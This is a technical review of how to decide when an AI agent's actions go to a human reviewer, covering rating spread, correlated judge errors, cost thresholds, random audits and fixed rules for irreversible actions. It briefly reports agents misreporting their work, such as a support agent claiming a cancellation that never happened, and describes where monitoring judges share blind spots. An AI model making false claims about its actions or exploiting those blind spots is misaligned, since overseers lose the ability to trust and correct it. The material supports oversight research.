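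Models can also give similar average safety scores that differ widely from people's. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared human and model scores for customer-service calls, including scores for how safely the agent handled irreversible actions. On that measure, three human annotators gave one set of telecom calls average scores of 0.98, 0.87 and 0.88, while the averages from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 work out at about 0.18 and 0.16. The gap between people and models was much smaller on retail calls. These averages cover whole sets of calls, so they don't show how often the two models agreed on a particular call.

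Severity data are lacking partly because of how researchers label agent runs. *ScopeBench* records a violation whether a run crosses the boundary once or twenty times, and Ye and colleagues give a safety score of zero for any forbidden action. Testing how spread relates to severity would require graded labels, like the 0–10 harm scale that Anthropic applied to past coding sessions.

### Comments that people disagree about

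The best evidence on contested cases comes from content moderation, because some datasets keep every human rater's label. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, used 142,658 online comments, each labeled with the share of raters who called it toxic. A comment is most contested when that share is 50%, and Yadav deliberately included many such comments in the sample.

Yadav tested a cheap commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. In one call, Yadav asked it whether a comment was toxic, along with nine narrower questions. Yadav then compared two signals. The first is the model's confidence, measured by how close its main answer is to 50%. The second is the average entropy of its answers to six of the narrower questions, which cover severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, attacks on identity and sexual content.

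Yadav calls this second signal "decomposition-spread". It is high when the model is unsure about many aspects of a comment, and it doesn't measure how much the answers differ from one another. If all six answers are 50%, they are identical, but the signal is at its maximum of 1 bit. If three are 2% and three are 98%, the signal is only 0.14 bits, even though the answers differ widely.

The split questions had an AUROC of 0.75 for finding the quarter of comments that people disagreed about most. The model's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The model often gave confident ratings to sarcastic comments that divided people. For instance, it gave a 96% probability of toxicity to a comment thanking someone for showing that they lacked a functioning brain, which 59% of people called toxic.

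Asking different questions revealed this. Repeating the main question probably would not have, because the model's answers to the same comment had a standard deviation of only 0.009 over five repeats, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The choice of questions also mattered. Three other questions, about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person, gave an AUROC of 0.52. Having fewer questions didn't fully explain this low score. Yadav tested all 20 possible sets of three from the original six, and every set did better, with an average of 0.72. The original six matched the categories in the dataset, which seem to be what people were disagreeing about.

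The advantage doesn't transfer reliably. On a subset of 435 comments, it shrank to 0.045 for the same model and was 0.082 for a general language model. Specialist toxicity classifiers did better with their own confidence. On 7,599 comments from a hate-speech dataset, the split questions reached only 0.52. An agent gate might similarly use separate questions about reversibility, consent, data exposure and cost, but a developer would first have to find out whether reviewers disagree about those things.

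### Contested comments and costly decisions

Yadav also asked which signal would save the most money. In the main version of this test, leaving up a toxic comment costs 5 units, removing a harmless one costs 1 and a human review costs 0.5. The share of people who called the comment toxic serves as the probability that it is toxic:

| People who call it toxic | Cost of leaving it up | Cost of removing it | Saved by a review |
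|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 in 6 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| 1 in 50 | 0.10 | 0.98 | −0.40 |

The most contested comment is not worth reviewing here, because removing it carries no greater loss than asking a person. Review reduces the loss most where the two automatic decisions carry equal losses, which is at 1 in 6.

The ranking of the two signals therefore reversed. Escalating by the model's own confidence scored 0.504 on a summary of cost across all levels of coverage, where lower is better. Escalating by the split questions scored 0.542, almost the same as choosing comments at random (0.546). The model's confidence did better at every cost ratio of 3 to 1 or more, and the split questions did better only at 2 to 1.

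The model's uncorrected confidence reduced costs only because it happened to pick out comments near the decision threshold, the 1-in-6 point where review saves the most. The model exaggerated toxicity so much that when it gave a probability of 50%, only about 24% of people would call the comment toxic, so the comments it was least sure about lay near that threshold. After Yadav corrected the probabilities, choosing comments by closeness to 50% did worse than choosing at random, at 0.554, while choosing by closeness to the 1-in-6 point again scored 0.504.

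The same separation should apply to agents. The apology email that the head of support and the general counsel disagree about may cost little whether or not it is reviewed. Overwriting a shared branch may cost a great deal, even though almost everyone would agree it was wrong. A purely financial rule would therefore send the overwrite for human review but not the email. But Yadav's formula gives no value to having the right person make a contested choice, which for some organisations is the main purpose of a review.

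### Similar reasons, different verdicts

Wawer and Chudziak looked for contested comments by prompting GPT-5.4 Nano to judge each comment from five perspectives: preventing harm, understanding context, upholding community norms, protecting free expression and applying the law. For each perspective, the model decided whether to keep or remove the comment and explained why. The researchers used embeddings to measure how similar the explanations were, then sorted 1,000 comments from the hate-speech dataset into four groups. Verdicts count as "same" below if at least four of the five match. Human disagreement is measured from 0 to 1.

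| Explanations | Verdicts | Comments | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Same | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Different | 127 | 0.81 |

They interpret the last group as a possible sign of conflicting values, since the raters notice the same things but weigh them differently. One of these comments accused an unnamed group of destroying "everything we built". The harm and community raters wanted to remove it, while the free-expression and legal raters wanted to keep it. People were also sharply divided, at 0.82. However, missing context might explain the split just as well, because nobody could tell which group the comment meant.

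The four-way grouping was the best of the methods that didn't train on human labels at finding the quarter of comments with the most human disagreement:

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| One rater's stated confidence | 0.61 |
| Self-consistency over ten samples | 0.64 |
| Vote entropy across the five perspectives | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy over ten samples | 0.67 |
| Average difference between explanations | 0.68 |
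| Four-way grouping | 0.72 |
| Classifier trained on 200 labelled comments | 0.73 |

Most of the information about human disagreement seems to come from the verdicts. When the rows of the first table are combined, average human disagreement was 0.38 when the raters' verdicts were the same and 0.74 when they differed. Among comments with different verdicts, the average was only 0.08 higher when the explanations were similar. Among comments with the same verdict, similar explanations also went with more human disagreement, which counts against the idea that these are the safest cases to automate. That group has only 41 comments, though, so the result may be due to chance.

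The explanations are more useful for narrowing the list of comments to escalate. The raters split on 762 of the 1,000 comments, which is too many to send for review, while the group with similar explanations contains 127. But escalating only that group would miss at least about half of the most contested quarter, which is about 250 comments.

The result depended on using prompts with different perspectives. When all five prompts were identical, the grouping did slightly worse than simply measuring the difference between explanations, which fits with Yadav's finding that repeated answers to the same question hardly vary. With the original prompts, the grouping kept its advantage when the researchers switched to Claude Sonnet 4.5 or MiniMax M3.

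### How often people disagree about agent actions

Moderation datasets contain many contested comments, partly by design, but agent actions may be less divisive. Li, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *BARC-Bench*, tested agents on ordinary office requests with a hidden risk, such as booking a meeting about an employee's poor performance without showing the reason on a company-wide calendar. Three people reviewed 300 runs for safety violations, and any two of them agreed 93.3% of the time.

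That figure is probably too high for a gate. The reviewers saw the language model judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have made their answers more alike. The researchers also discussed ambiguous tasks and revised or dropped some. Other benchmarks remove disagreement more directly. For example, *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests how well computer-use agents plan, excluded six runs from its reference labels because its two annotators disagreed about them.

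On *ScopeBench*, all five annotators agreed on only 68 of the 100 runs, so two annotators agreed on average between 81% and 87% of the time, depending on how the votes split on the other 32 runs. For individual tool calls, which are closer to what a gate evaluates, all five gave the same label 88.1% of the time.

If contested actions are uncommon, a signal that works on comments will send reviewers a higher proportion of uncontested cases. Suppose a cutoff on spread escalates 60% of contested cases and 25% of uncontested ones. If a quarter of all cases are contested, 44% of the escalated cases will be contested. If only a tenth are contested, that share falls to 21%.

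Both benchmarks show a strong link between contested and misjudged runs. The figures below for Li and colleagues follow from their published percentages if every reviewer gave a yes-or-no verdict on every run and all the percentages refer to all 300 runs.

| Benchmark | Judge against the majority, people unanimous | Judge against the majority, people split |
|---|---|---|
| *ScopeBench* | 1 of 68 | 8 of 32 |
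| *BARC-Bench* | 5 of 270 | 25 of 30 |

The judges rarely contradicted a unanimous group of people, and in most of their "errors" at least one person agreed with the judge. If developers kept only the majority label in the trusted sample, all of these runs would count as misjudged, and a signal that detects contested actions would look like a good detector of mistakes. Developers should therefore keep each person's label and report misjudged and contested actions separately.

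These are disagreements among people, and it is unknown whether the spread of risk ratings would identify the same runs. This would not be hard to test, because the annotators' separate labels for the 100 *ScopeBench* runs are public. A researcher could have several models rate each tool call before its result is known, then check whether the ratings spread most on the calls that divided the five annotators.

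## Errors on which all the ratings agree

When every rating of an action is wrong in the same way, as with the uploaded log that held a password, the spread is near zero, and a rule that relies on spread will treat the action as one of its easiest cases. How often this happens depends partly on whether more samples, other prompts or other models would produce different ratings.

### Errors that a model repeats

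In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if a model's answer at temperature 0 is wrong and 15 sampled answers all mean the same thing. They counted these errors on trivia and science questions in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Repeated sampling could therefore expose a smaller share of the larger models' errors.

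Semantic entropy detected inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but self-consistent ones with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54. A self-consistent error has an entropy of about zero almost by definition, while correct answers sometimes vary, so correct answers look slightly more suspicious by this measure. Asking the model whether its answer was true worked somewhat better on self-consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.75.

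Mohammadi's simulated support desk shows one way that such errors arise. In one run, the agent ended its reply to the customer by claiming to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the record. A judge checked all six steps of the refund procedure, found them in order and passed the run. None of the steps covered the content of the reply, so a second sample from the judge would probably have missed the claim too. Flagging a run when any of three samples flags it still misses most of these invented claims. If 5% of runs contained a fault, this rule would also lower the share of flagged runs with a real fault from 82% to 70%.

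Varying the prompt does not always expose errors on which the samples agree. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 participants in a graduate computing course wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a graduate science question, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried them. GPT-4.1 is an old model and the questions were very hard for it, so the 48% is a poor guide to current raters, but the same errors did persist across differently worded prompts.

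Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. In a smaller test, reordering the four options changed the content of GPT-4.1's majority answer on 44% of questions. A gate can vary the order of its risk labels without taking more samples, which should expose this kind of false agreement.

### Why the consistent group can contain most of the errors

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how the errors of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 divide between consistent and inconsistent answers. Despite the title, the models answered financial questions rather than judging work. The researchers took 200 questions from each of four sets and altered each in up to ten ways, such as rewording it, translating it or reordering the options. They made three versions of each alteration and compared the models' answers with their answers to the original question.

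| Answers | Correct | Wrong | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 20,792 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 2,378 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 23,170 | 8.7% |

The odds of error are 8.2 times as high among inconsistent answers (801 to 1,577) as among consistent ones (1,213 to 19,579). But a person who reviewed every inconsistent answer, about 10% of the total, would find only 801 of the 2,014 errors, or 40%. The answers left to automatic decision would still have an error rate of 5.8%, compared with 8.7% for all answers.

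Both results hold because the consistent group is so much larger:

$$\frac{\text{consistent errors}}{\text{inconsistent errors}}=\frac{20{,}792}{2{,}378}\times\frac{5.8\%}{33.7\%}\approx 8.7\times 0.17\approx 1.5$$

The inconsistent group would contain most of the errors only if its error rate were more than 8.7 times the consistent group's, and it was 5.8 times. The ratio of odds was higher, at 8.2, but each group's share of the errors depends on the ratio of rates. The condition is harder to meet at a gate where most actions are routine. If the ratings agree on 99% of actions, the other 1% must have an error rate 99 times as high to contain half of the errors.

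The filter is still much better than choosing answers at random, since a random 2,378 answers would contain about 207 errors. Inconsistency, treated as a yes-or-no signal, has an AUROC of about 0.66 in these data, similar to the results for panels of judges.

A stricter threshold would not have helped much. When Zhang and colleagues raised the consistency threshold from 0.5 to 1, consistent errors fell only from 7.2% to 5.05% of all observations. They see this as evidence of a stable property of the models, but the scoring explains part of it. When a multiple-choice question is answered four times, one differing answer lowers the consistency score to 0.59, so every threshold above that already requires complete agreement. Asking more versions of each question might have exposed more errors.

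The share of errors in the consistent group also varied, from 48% for the easier of two investment exams to 83% for calculations from financial tables. A developer therefore can't assume that the overall figure of 60% applies to a gate.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the panel's answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The panel was unanimous on 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with 36.9% of the other 681. Reviewing every split vote would find about 90% of the panel's errors but would mean reviewing 68% of the pairs. Kohli deliberately included many pairs that divided people, so some of these errors are on pairs whose right answer is disputed.

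If the nine models had made independent errors, only about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts would have been wrong, and the majority vote would have been about 94% accurate. The majority vote was actually 72.0% accurate, and the best single model was 71.8% accurate.

### The effective number of raters

The loss from shared errors can be expressed as a smaller number of independent raters. Let *e*ᵢ be 1 if rater *i* misjudges an action and 0 otherwise. Suppose that all *n* raters have the same variance *σ*² and that the errors of any two have correlation *r*. The variance of the average error is then

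$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i\right)=\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)r\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr]$$

The first term in the numerator adds the *n* variances. The second adds a covariance of *rσ*² for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of raters. For *m* independent raters, the variance would be *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

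$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

This equals *n* when errors are independent and 1 when they are identical. It approaches 1/*r* as the panel grows, so a correlation of 0.5 limits any panel to the equivalent of two raters.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) applied the formula to models that choose the better of two responses. Their main panel consisted of five small open-weight models with two prompts each, and another of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports the same measure for a panel that checked labels for online shopping products.

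| Panel | Raters | Error correlation | Effective raters | Limit, 1/*r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Frontier models, Hossain and colleagues | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Sentence pairs, Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Product labels, *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

The effective number measures how independent the raters' errors are, not how accurate the raters are. Ten raters that flipped coins would have an effective number of ten, because their errors would be independent. On a shared set of 400 pairs, the majority vote of the three frontier models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 60.3% for the ten open-weight raters, with ties counted as errors.

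For a gate that relies on spread, it is more useful to know how often a second rater disagrees when the first is wrong. If both have error rate *p* and give two-way verdicts, this probability is

$$(1-p)(1-r)$$

The frontier models had an error rate of about 8%. If their errors were independent, a second model would disagree with the first on 92% of the first model's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, it would disagree on only about 40%, and the two models would give the same wrong rating on the other 60%.

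### Different providers, similar mistakes

Using models from different companies may do little to reduce this correlation. Among the frontier models Hossain and colleagues tested, the average correlation was 0.42 for models from different providers and 0.40 for three Gemini models. In Kohli's panel, the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the effective number from 2.2 to 1.9, and so did asking for written reasoning. Changing the wording, label order or temperature hardly affected it.

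*SynthAVE* gives more support to using several model families. It reports a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. A developer who starts with one model per vendor still needs to measure whether the models' errors differ.

Zhang and colleagues found shared errors in more recent models too. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both answered 4,264 items. If their errors were independent, both would have been wrong on about 45 of them. Both were wrong on 282, and consistently wrong on 159 of those. Part of the excess is because some questions are harder than others, but a gate based on disagreement will miss these errors whatever their cause.

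The result from Tan and colleagues looks more encouraging. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model also repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. But the models differed greatly in size, and open questions allow many different wrong answers, unlike a choice between "safe" and "risky".

Different types of model can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested Jev, which returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers and writes no text. The researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of graded work and checked how three ordinary language models judged the same 84 cases. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected from independent errors. For Decider, a similar model from Perplexity, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

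When several people had rated the work, they disagreed about 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors. This weakens the evidence that the models were wrong, but it also means that the models' agreement hid disagreement among people.

The shared errors limited the value of a second opinion. The researchers simulated a system that kept Jev's confident verdicts and sent the rest to a language model. Even with thresholds chosen using the correct answers, the system beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. It never sent Jev's confident errors to a language model, and the language models would have repeated most of them.

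### Auditing actions on which the ratings agree

If people review only disputed actions, the developer can't know how many errors remain among the unanimous ones. To estimate this, the developer can run a random audit, in which the gate selects a small share of unanimous actions and a person labels them without seeing the ratings. Zhang and colleagues similarly recommend labelling a small sample before relying on consistency in a new field, then reporting the error rate among the accepted answers.

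Suppose a gate has decided 10,000 actions on which all ratings agreed. A person audits 200 of them (2%) and finds three misjudged. Each audited action represents 50, so the estimate is 150 misjudged actions. With so few errors found, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 30 to 430. Even if the audit had found no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 150 actions.

The audit result should change the figures the developer reports. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customer transactions, argues that a judge's measured miss rate should be used to correct its quality figures, not just reported beside them. If reviewers found 100 misjudged actions among the disputed ones and the audit implies another 150 among the rest, spread caught 40% of a total of about 250.

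Audits are an inefficient way to catch individual errors. In the financial data, checking 1,000 consistent answers would find about 58 errors, while checking 1,000 inconsistent ones would find about 337. An audit after the action is also too late to prevent harm. Audits are mainly useful for showing which kinds of action the raters misjudge, so that the developer can change the prompt or add a rule. To catch the invented claims at Mohammadi's support desk, for example, the judge could check every claim in the reply against the record.

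The same labels can help estimate the correlation between raters, but random audits alone may contain too few errors. Kohli's estimates became stable with about 200 items, on a task where each model was wrong about a third of the time. If a rater misjudges 2% of actions, 200 random actions will contain only about four of its errors. A developer can add known difficult cases to capture more errors, but should leave them out when estimating the overall error rate.

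### Choosing raters with different errors

Hossain and colleagues also combined strong and weak models. The errors of frontier and small open-weight models had an average correlation of only 0.07, so combining them raised the effective number of raters. The effect on accuracy was mixed. The table covers 400 general comparisons and 300 from a safety dataset:

| Panel | Effective raters, general | Majority correct, general | Effective raters, safety | Majority correct, safety |
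|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three frontier models, different providers | 1.4 | 93.3% | 1.4 | 68.0% |
| Six frontier models | 1.9 | 90.0% | 2.0 | 67.3% |
| Five open-weight models | 2.8 | 70.5% | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| The last two panels combined | 3.8 | 91.5% | 3.1 | 71.3% |

On the general comparisons, the mixed panel beat the six frontier models but not the best three. On the safety comparisons, where frontier models had little advantage, it was the most accurate of the four panels, but it beat the open-weight panel by only seven pairs.

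A weak rater also creates many false alarms. The averages for the general comparisons imply roughly the following for a first rater that is 92% accurate:

| Second rater | Disagrees when the first is wrong | Disagrees when the first is right |
|---|---|---|
| Another frontier model, 92% accurate | 40% | 4% |
| Open-weight model, 66% accurate | 55% | 33% |

The weaker model reveals more of the first rater's errors, but it also disagrees with a third of the correct verdicts. The second frontier model would be the better choice when reviewers are limited, even though its errors are much more similar to the first rater's.

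The ideal second rater is about as accurate as the first but makes different mistakes. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from different developers. They measured how similar a model's answers were to one another, then subtracted their average similarity to the other models' answers. A large difference means that the model's answers are consistent with one another but differ from the other models' answers.

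This difference separated wrong answers from correct ones best when a model's own answers hardly varied. Among the 5% of answers with the least variation, wrong ones had clearly higher cross-model disagreement than correct ones. Two samples from each of the five models also gave a better overall measure of uncertainty than ten samples from one. The method worked best on tasks with a single correct answer, so it may suit factual questions about an action better than judgments of how much harm is acceptable.

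### A second model's surprise

Two raters can give the same label with very different confidence. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measure how unlikely a second model finds the first model's answer. The second model reads the answer without writing one of its own. If it gives probability *p*ₜ to token *t* of an answer with *T* tokens, the cross-model perplexity is

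$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

The perplexity is 1 if the second model gave every token a probability of 100%, and 10 if it gave each token 10%. For a risk label that is a single token, the perplexity is 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability the second model gave that label. If two raters both choose "safe", the perplexity is 1.8 when the second gives "safe" a probability of 55% and 1.01 when it gives 99%, although the votes are the same in both cases.

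On multiple-choice exam questions, cross-model perplexity detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with about 0.60 for the first model's own entropy. The second model did not have to be larger. Qwen-7B's perplexity on OLMo-7B's answers had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.50 for OLMo-7B's own entropy.

The advantage was small on school maths problems, at 0.62 against 0.58, and the first model's own entropy did slightly better on trivia questions without a supporting passage. The signal failed when Qwen-7B read Mistral-7B's answers on a trivia set with passages. Its AUROC was 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy. The two models were almost equally accurate, and Gorbett and Jana attribute the failure to shared gaps in their knowledge. All the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

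Asking the second model for its own answer and checking whether it matched the first worked about as well on the exam questions and much better on the maths problems, with an AUROC of 0.90. Because a risk label is short, generating a second rating takes little more compute than having the second model read the first. A gate could collect the second rating and use its probability to rank the actions on which both raters agree. SCUR's gains on high-agreement cases also support this approach, though Gorbett and Jana did not test their method on agent actions.

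### Fixed rules for irreversible actions

Every method that compares ratings can catch an error only if at least one rating differs from the rest, and a misleading input can push them all in the same direction. A program can require a person's approval, whatever the ratings are, for a few actions that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only backup or paying a large sum to a new recipient.

The closest evidence comes from agents that work with medical records. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted eight kinds of error into correct agent runs, producing 416 faulty runs. Six open-weight models judged the runs. Given only the final answer, the models flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged. They were much better at separating faulty runs from correct ones when given the record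 system's actual responses.

The models and a rule-based checker together detected 97% of the inserted errors. The checker could read the full patient record, so the result was due to better information as well as fixed rules. Many gates can also use fixed rules and better information, since a program can look up whether a backup exists or a recipient is new.

Fixed rules can miss errors too. The original grader for these medical tasks accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. A rule on deletions will miss a command that empties a file by overwriting it, unless the rule's author thought of that case. Random audits should therefore include actions that passed the fixed rules as well as those on which the raters agreed.

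## Setting the rule that sends an action to a person

A gate can allow an action, block it or send it to a person. The best choice depends on how likely the action is to be dangerous and how bad each kind of mistake would be. This section assumes for now that the reviewer is always right. That is a strong assumption. In *READY or Not* (2026), a study of deploying agents in companies, lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points.

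### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that an action is dangerous, given its ratings and anything else the gate knows about it. Let *M* be the cost of allowing a dangerous action, *B* the cost of blocking a safe one, and *R* the cost of a review. Allowing the action has an expected cost of *pM*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*. A review costs less than either when

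$$\frac{R}{M}<p<1-\frac{R}{B}$$

Suppose a missed danger costs 50, a wrong block costs 5 and a review costs 1. The gate should then escalate when *p* is between 0.02 and 0.80:

| *p* | Allow | Block | Review | Saved by a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 4.95 | 1 | −0.50 |
| 0.05 | 2.50 | 4.75 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 0.09 | 4.50 | 4.55 | 1 | 3.50 |
| 0.50 | 25.00 | 2.50 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 0.90 | 45.00 | 0.50 | 1 | −0.50 |

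The last column compares a review with whichever automatic decision has the lower expected cost. As in Yadav's test on comments, a review saves the most where the two automatic decisions have equal expected costs, which here is at *p* = *B*/(*M* + *B*), or 1 in 11. If a review cost more than about 4.5, it would never be worthwhile.

The band is lopsided, so a symmetric measure of uncertainty such as entropy picks the wrong cases. Entropy is highest at *p* = 0.50, where a review saves less than half as much as it does at 0.09. Entropy is also the same at 0.10 and 0.90, although a review saves 3.50 at 0.10 and wastes 0.50 at 0.90. Using the share of "risky" votes in place of *p* adds another error, because two risky votes out of five might mean a 5% chance of danger for one type of action and 60% for another, and only a trusted sample can show which chance applies to which type.

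Spread matters only if it changes *p* or the expected severity of the harm. Suppose that, among past actions with a mean rating near 46, 12% were dangerous when the ratings were widely spread and 4% when they were close together. Spread then helps predict danger, but it doesn't change the decision, because both rates are high enough that the gate should escalate the action. If the second rate were 1%, the gate should escalate only the actions with widely spread ratings.

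The band depends on how severe an action's worst outcome is. If that outcome would cost 5,000 instead of 50, the lower limit falls from 2% to 0.02%. Few gates could estimate *p* that precisely, so in practice a person should review every such action.

Turan's *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) applied similar penalties to 125 coding-agent actions. The gate could only allow an action or escalate it. The penalty was 50 for allowing an action that should have been blocked, 5 for allowing one that needed approval, and 1 for interrupting the user over a safe one. With risk scores from Claude Haiku, escalating everything gave the lowest penalty. With scores from Claude Sonnet, a stronger model, the gate could safely allow only a very small share of the actions. But Turan deliberately chose hard cases, and two thirds of them needed approval or a block. At an ordinary gate, most actions should have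 a *p* well below 2%.

### Small errors in a small probability

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same kind of threshold for a single type of error. A system should act on its own verdict when the probability that the verdict is right is at least 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a review to the cost of an error. With the costs above, the gate should allow an action without review only if it is at least 98% likely to be safe, and block it without review only if it is at least 80% likely to be dangerous.

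They also prove that a constant bias in the probabilities raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it more. The increase depends on where the true *p* lies in the band. If the true *p* is 5% and the gate estimates 1%, it allows the action at an expected cost of 2.50, which is 1.50 more than the cost of a review. If the true *p* is 78% and the gate estimates 82%, the same four-point error leads it to block the action at an expected cost of 1.10, only 0.10 more than a review. A developer should therefore check the estimates most carefully for actions that look nearly safe.

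A model left to decide for itself when to escalate can choose poorly, even when told how much worse a wrong answer is than escalating. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested models on decisions such as approving loans and flagging toxic comments. They told each model how accurate its prediction was likely to be, then asked whether to act on it or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when that accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano did so when it was about 91%. Telling Qwen3.5-9B that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating raised its share of correct choices only from 62.0% to 63.9%. When the model was given this information and also used extended reasoning, the share reached 78.8%.

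Fine-tuning the same model on worked cost calculations brought the share to almost 100%, but only when the prompt stated the accuracy. Without that figure, the model made one up and the share fell to about 84%. Comparing the costs takes one line of ordinary code, so it makes more sense to have the raters estimate risk and the code apply the rule.

### Forms a rule can take

The three actions from the earlier example, each rated five times from 0 to 100, show how the choice of rule changes what a person sees. The rules below use a cutoff of 50 for ratings and 15 for the standard deviation:

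| Rule for escalating | Discard unpushed work (20, 80, 25, 75, 30) | Install a package (45, 45, 50, 45, 45) | Upload a log that holds a password (10, 10, 5, 10, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High spread | Review | No review | No review |
| High mean or high spread | Review | No review | No review |
| Highest rating at least 50 | Review | Review | No review |
| Second-highest rating at least 50 | Review | No review | No review |
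| Fitted model, *p* from 0.02 to 0.80 | Review | No review | Review |
| Every irreversible action | Review | No review | Review |

Spread alone is the weakest rule. It would not escalate an action that all five raters scored 95, so the gate would need another rule to stop it. Adding the mean to the rule fixes this, though it doesn't change the outcome for these three actions.

If the gate uses the highest rating, a single warning is enough to send an action to a person, which suits cases where a missed danger could do serious harm. However, false alarms increase with the number of ratings. If a harmless action has a 2% chance of a stray high rating on each call, the rule escalates it 6% of the time with three ratings and 18% with ten. Using an upper quantile, such as the second-highest rating, reduces this problem. With ten ratings, the harmless action would then be escalated less than 2%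 of the time, but the gate would also miss a real danger that only one rating caught.

A fitted model estimates *p* from several facts at once. For illustration, suppose a developer has fitted this equation to a trusted sample:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=-6.5+0.05m+0.04s+t$$

Here *m* is the mean rating and *s* is the standard deviation. The term *t* depends on the type of action and is 0 for installing a package, 1 for deleting work and 2.5 for sending data outside the company. The estimates of *p* are 12% for discarding work, 1.6% for installing the package and 3.0% for uploading the log. The ratings of the upload are low and consistent, so it reaches a person only because similar uploads have caused harm before. Spread can also change a decision. If the ratings for the package had the same mean but a standard deviation of 29, the estimate would be 4.6% and the gate would send the installation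 to a person.

Mandatory review also catches the upload if the list's author counted uploads as irreversible. It needs no labelled data, so a developer can use it from the first day. It makes sense to check the mandatory list first and apply the fitted model to actions that aren't on it. Until there are enough labels to fit a model, the second-highest rating is a reasonable substitute.

### Two rules in use

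The access-control design by Fleming and colleagues sends a request to a person if its risk or uncertainty is high. An administrator gives each tool a fixed risk score based on its importance to the business, and a request takes the score of its riskiest tool. For example, the plan to isolate a compromised database scores 9.5 because it changes the firewall, although restoring the backup scores 7.0. A security officer who approves the plan grants access for about ten minutes.

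Taking the maximum prevents several harmless steps from lowering the score of an action that includes a dangerous one. But each score is assigned to a tool, so it doesn't reflect how the agent uses that tool. Posting to Slack scores 2.0 whether the message contains a count of sales leads or a password.

The two separate thresholds also fit the cost rule poorly. With limits of 8 for risk and 0.6 for uncertainty, a request scoring 7.9 and 0.59 goes through automatically, while one scoring 0.5 and 0.61 waits for a person. The acceptable level of uncertainty should fall as the stakes rise. The design also has no automatic block, so a person has to reject even obviously unacceptable requests.

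*BLINDSPOT* uses human review to label finished agent runs. Its pipeline first checks the record of tool calls, permissions and changes to the environment against the written policy. Language model judges then assess what those checks can't settle, and a person reviews the run if a judge's confidence is below a threshold. A gate could use the same order, so that raters only assess what a program can't check.

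### A threshold with a guarantee

The fitted model is only as good as its estimate of *p*. Another approach is to choose a cutoff on confidence and use a trusted sample to limit the error rate among the cases that pass it. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, did this for models that predict which of two answers people prefer. Their method has four steps:

1. **Simulate annotators.** Show the model five examples of choices made by one human annotator, and ask it to judge a new pair. Repeat this with examples from four other annotators, then average the probabilities. The model's confidence is the average probability of the answer it favours, which is lower when the simulated annotators disagree.
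2. **Collect a trusted sample.** The main tests used 500 pairs with human preferences.
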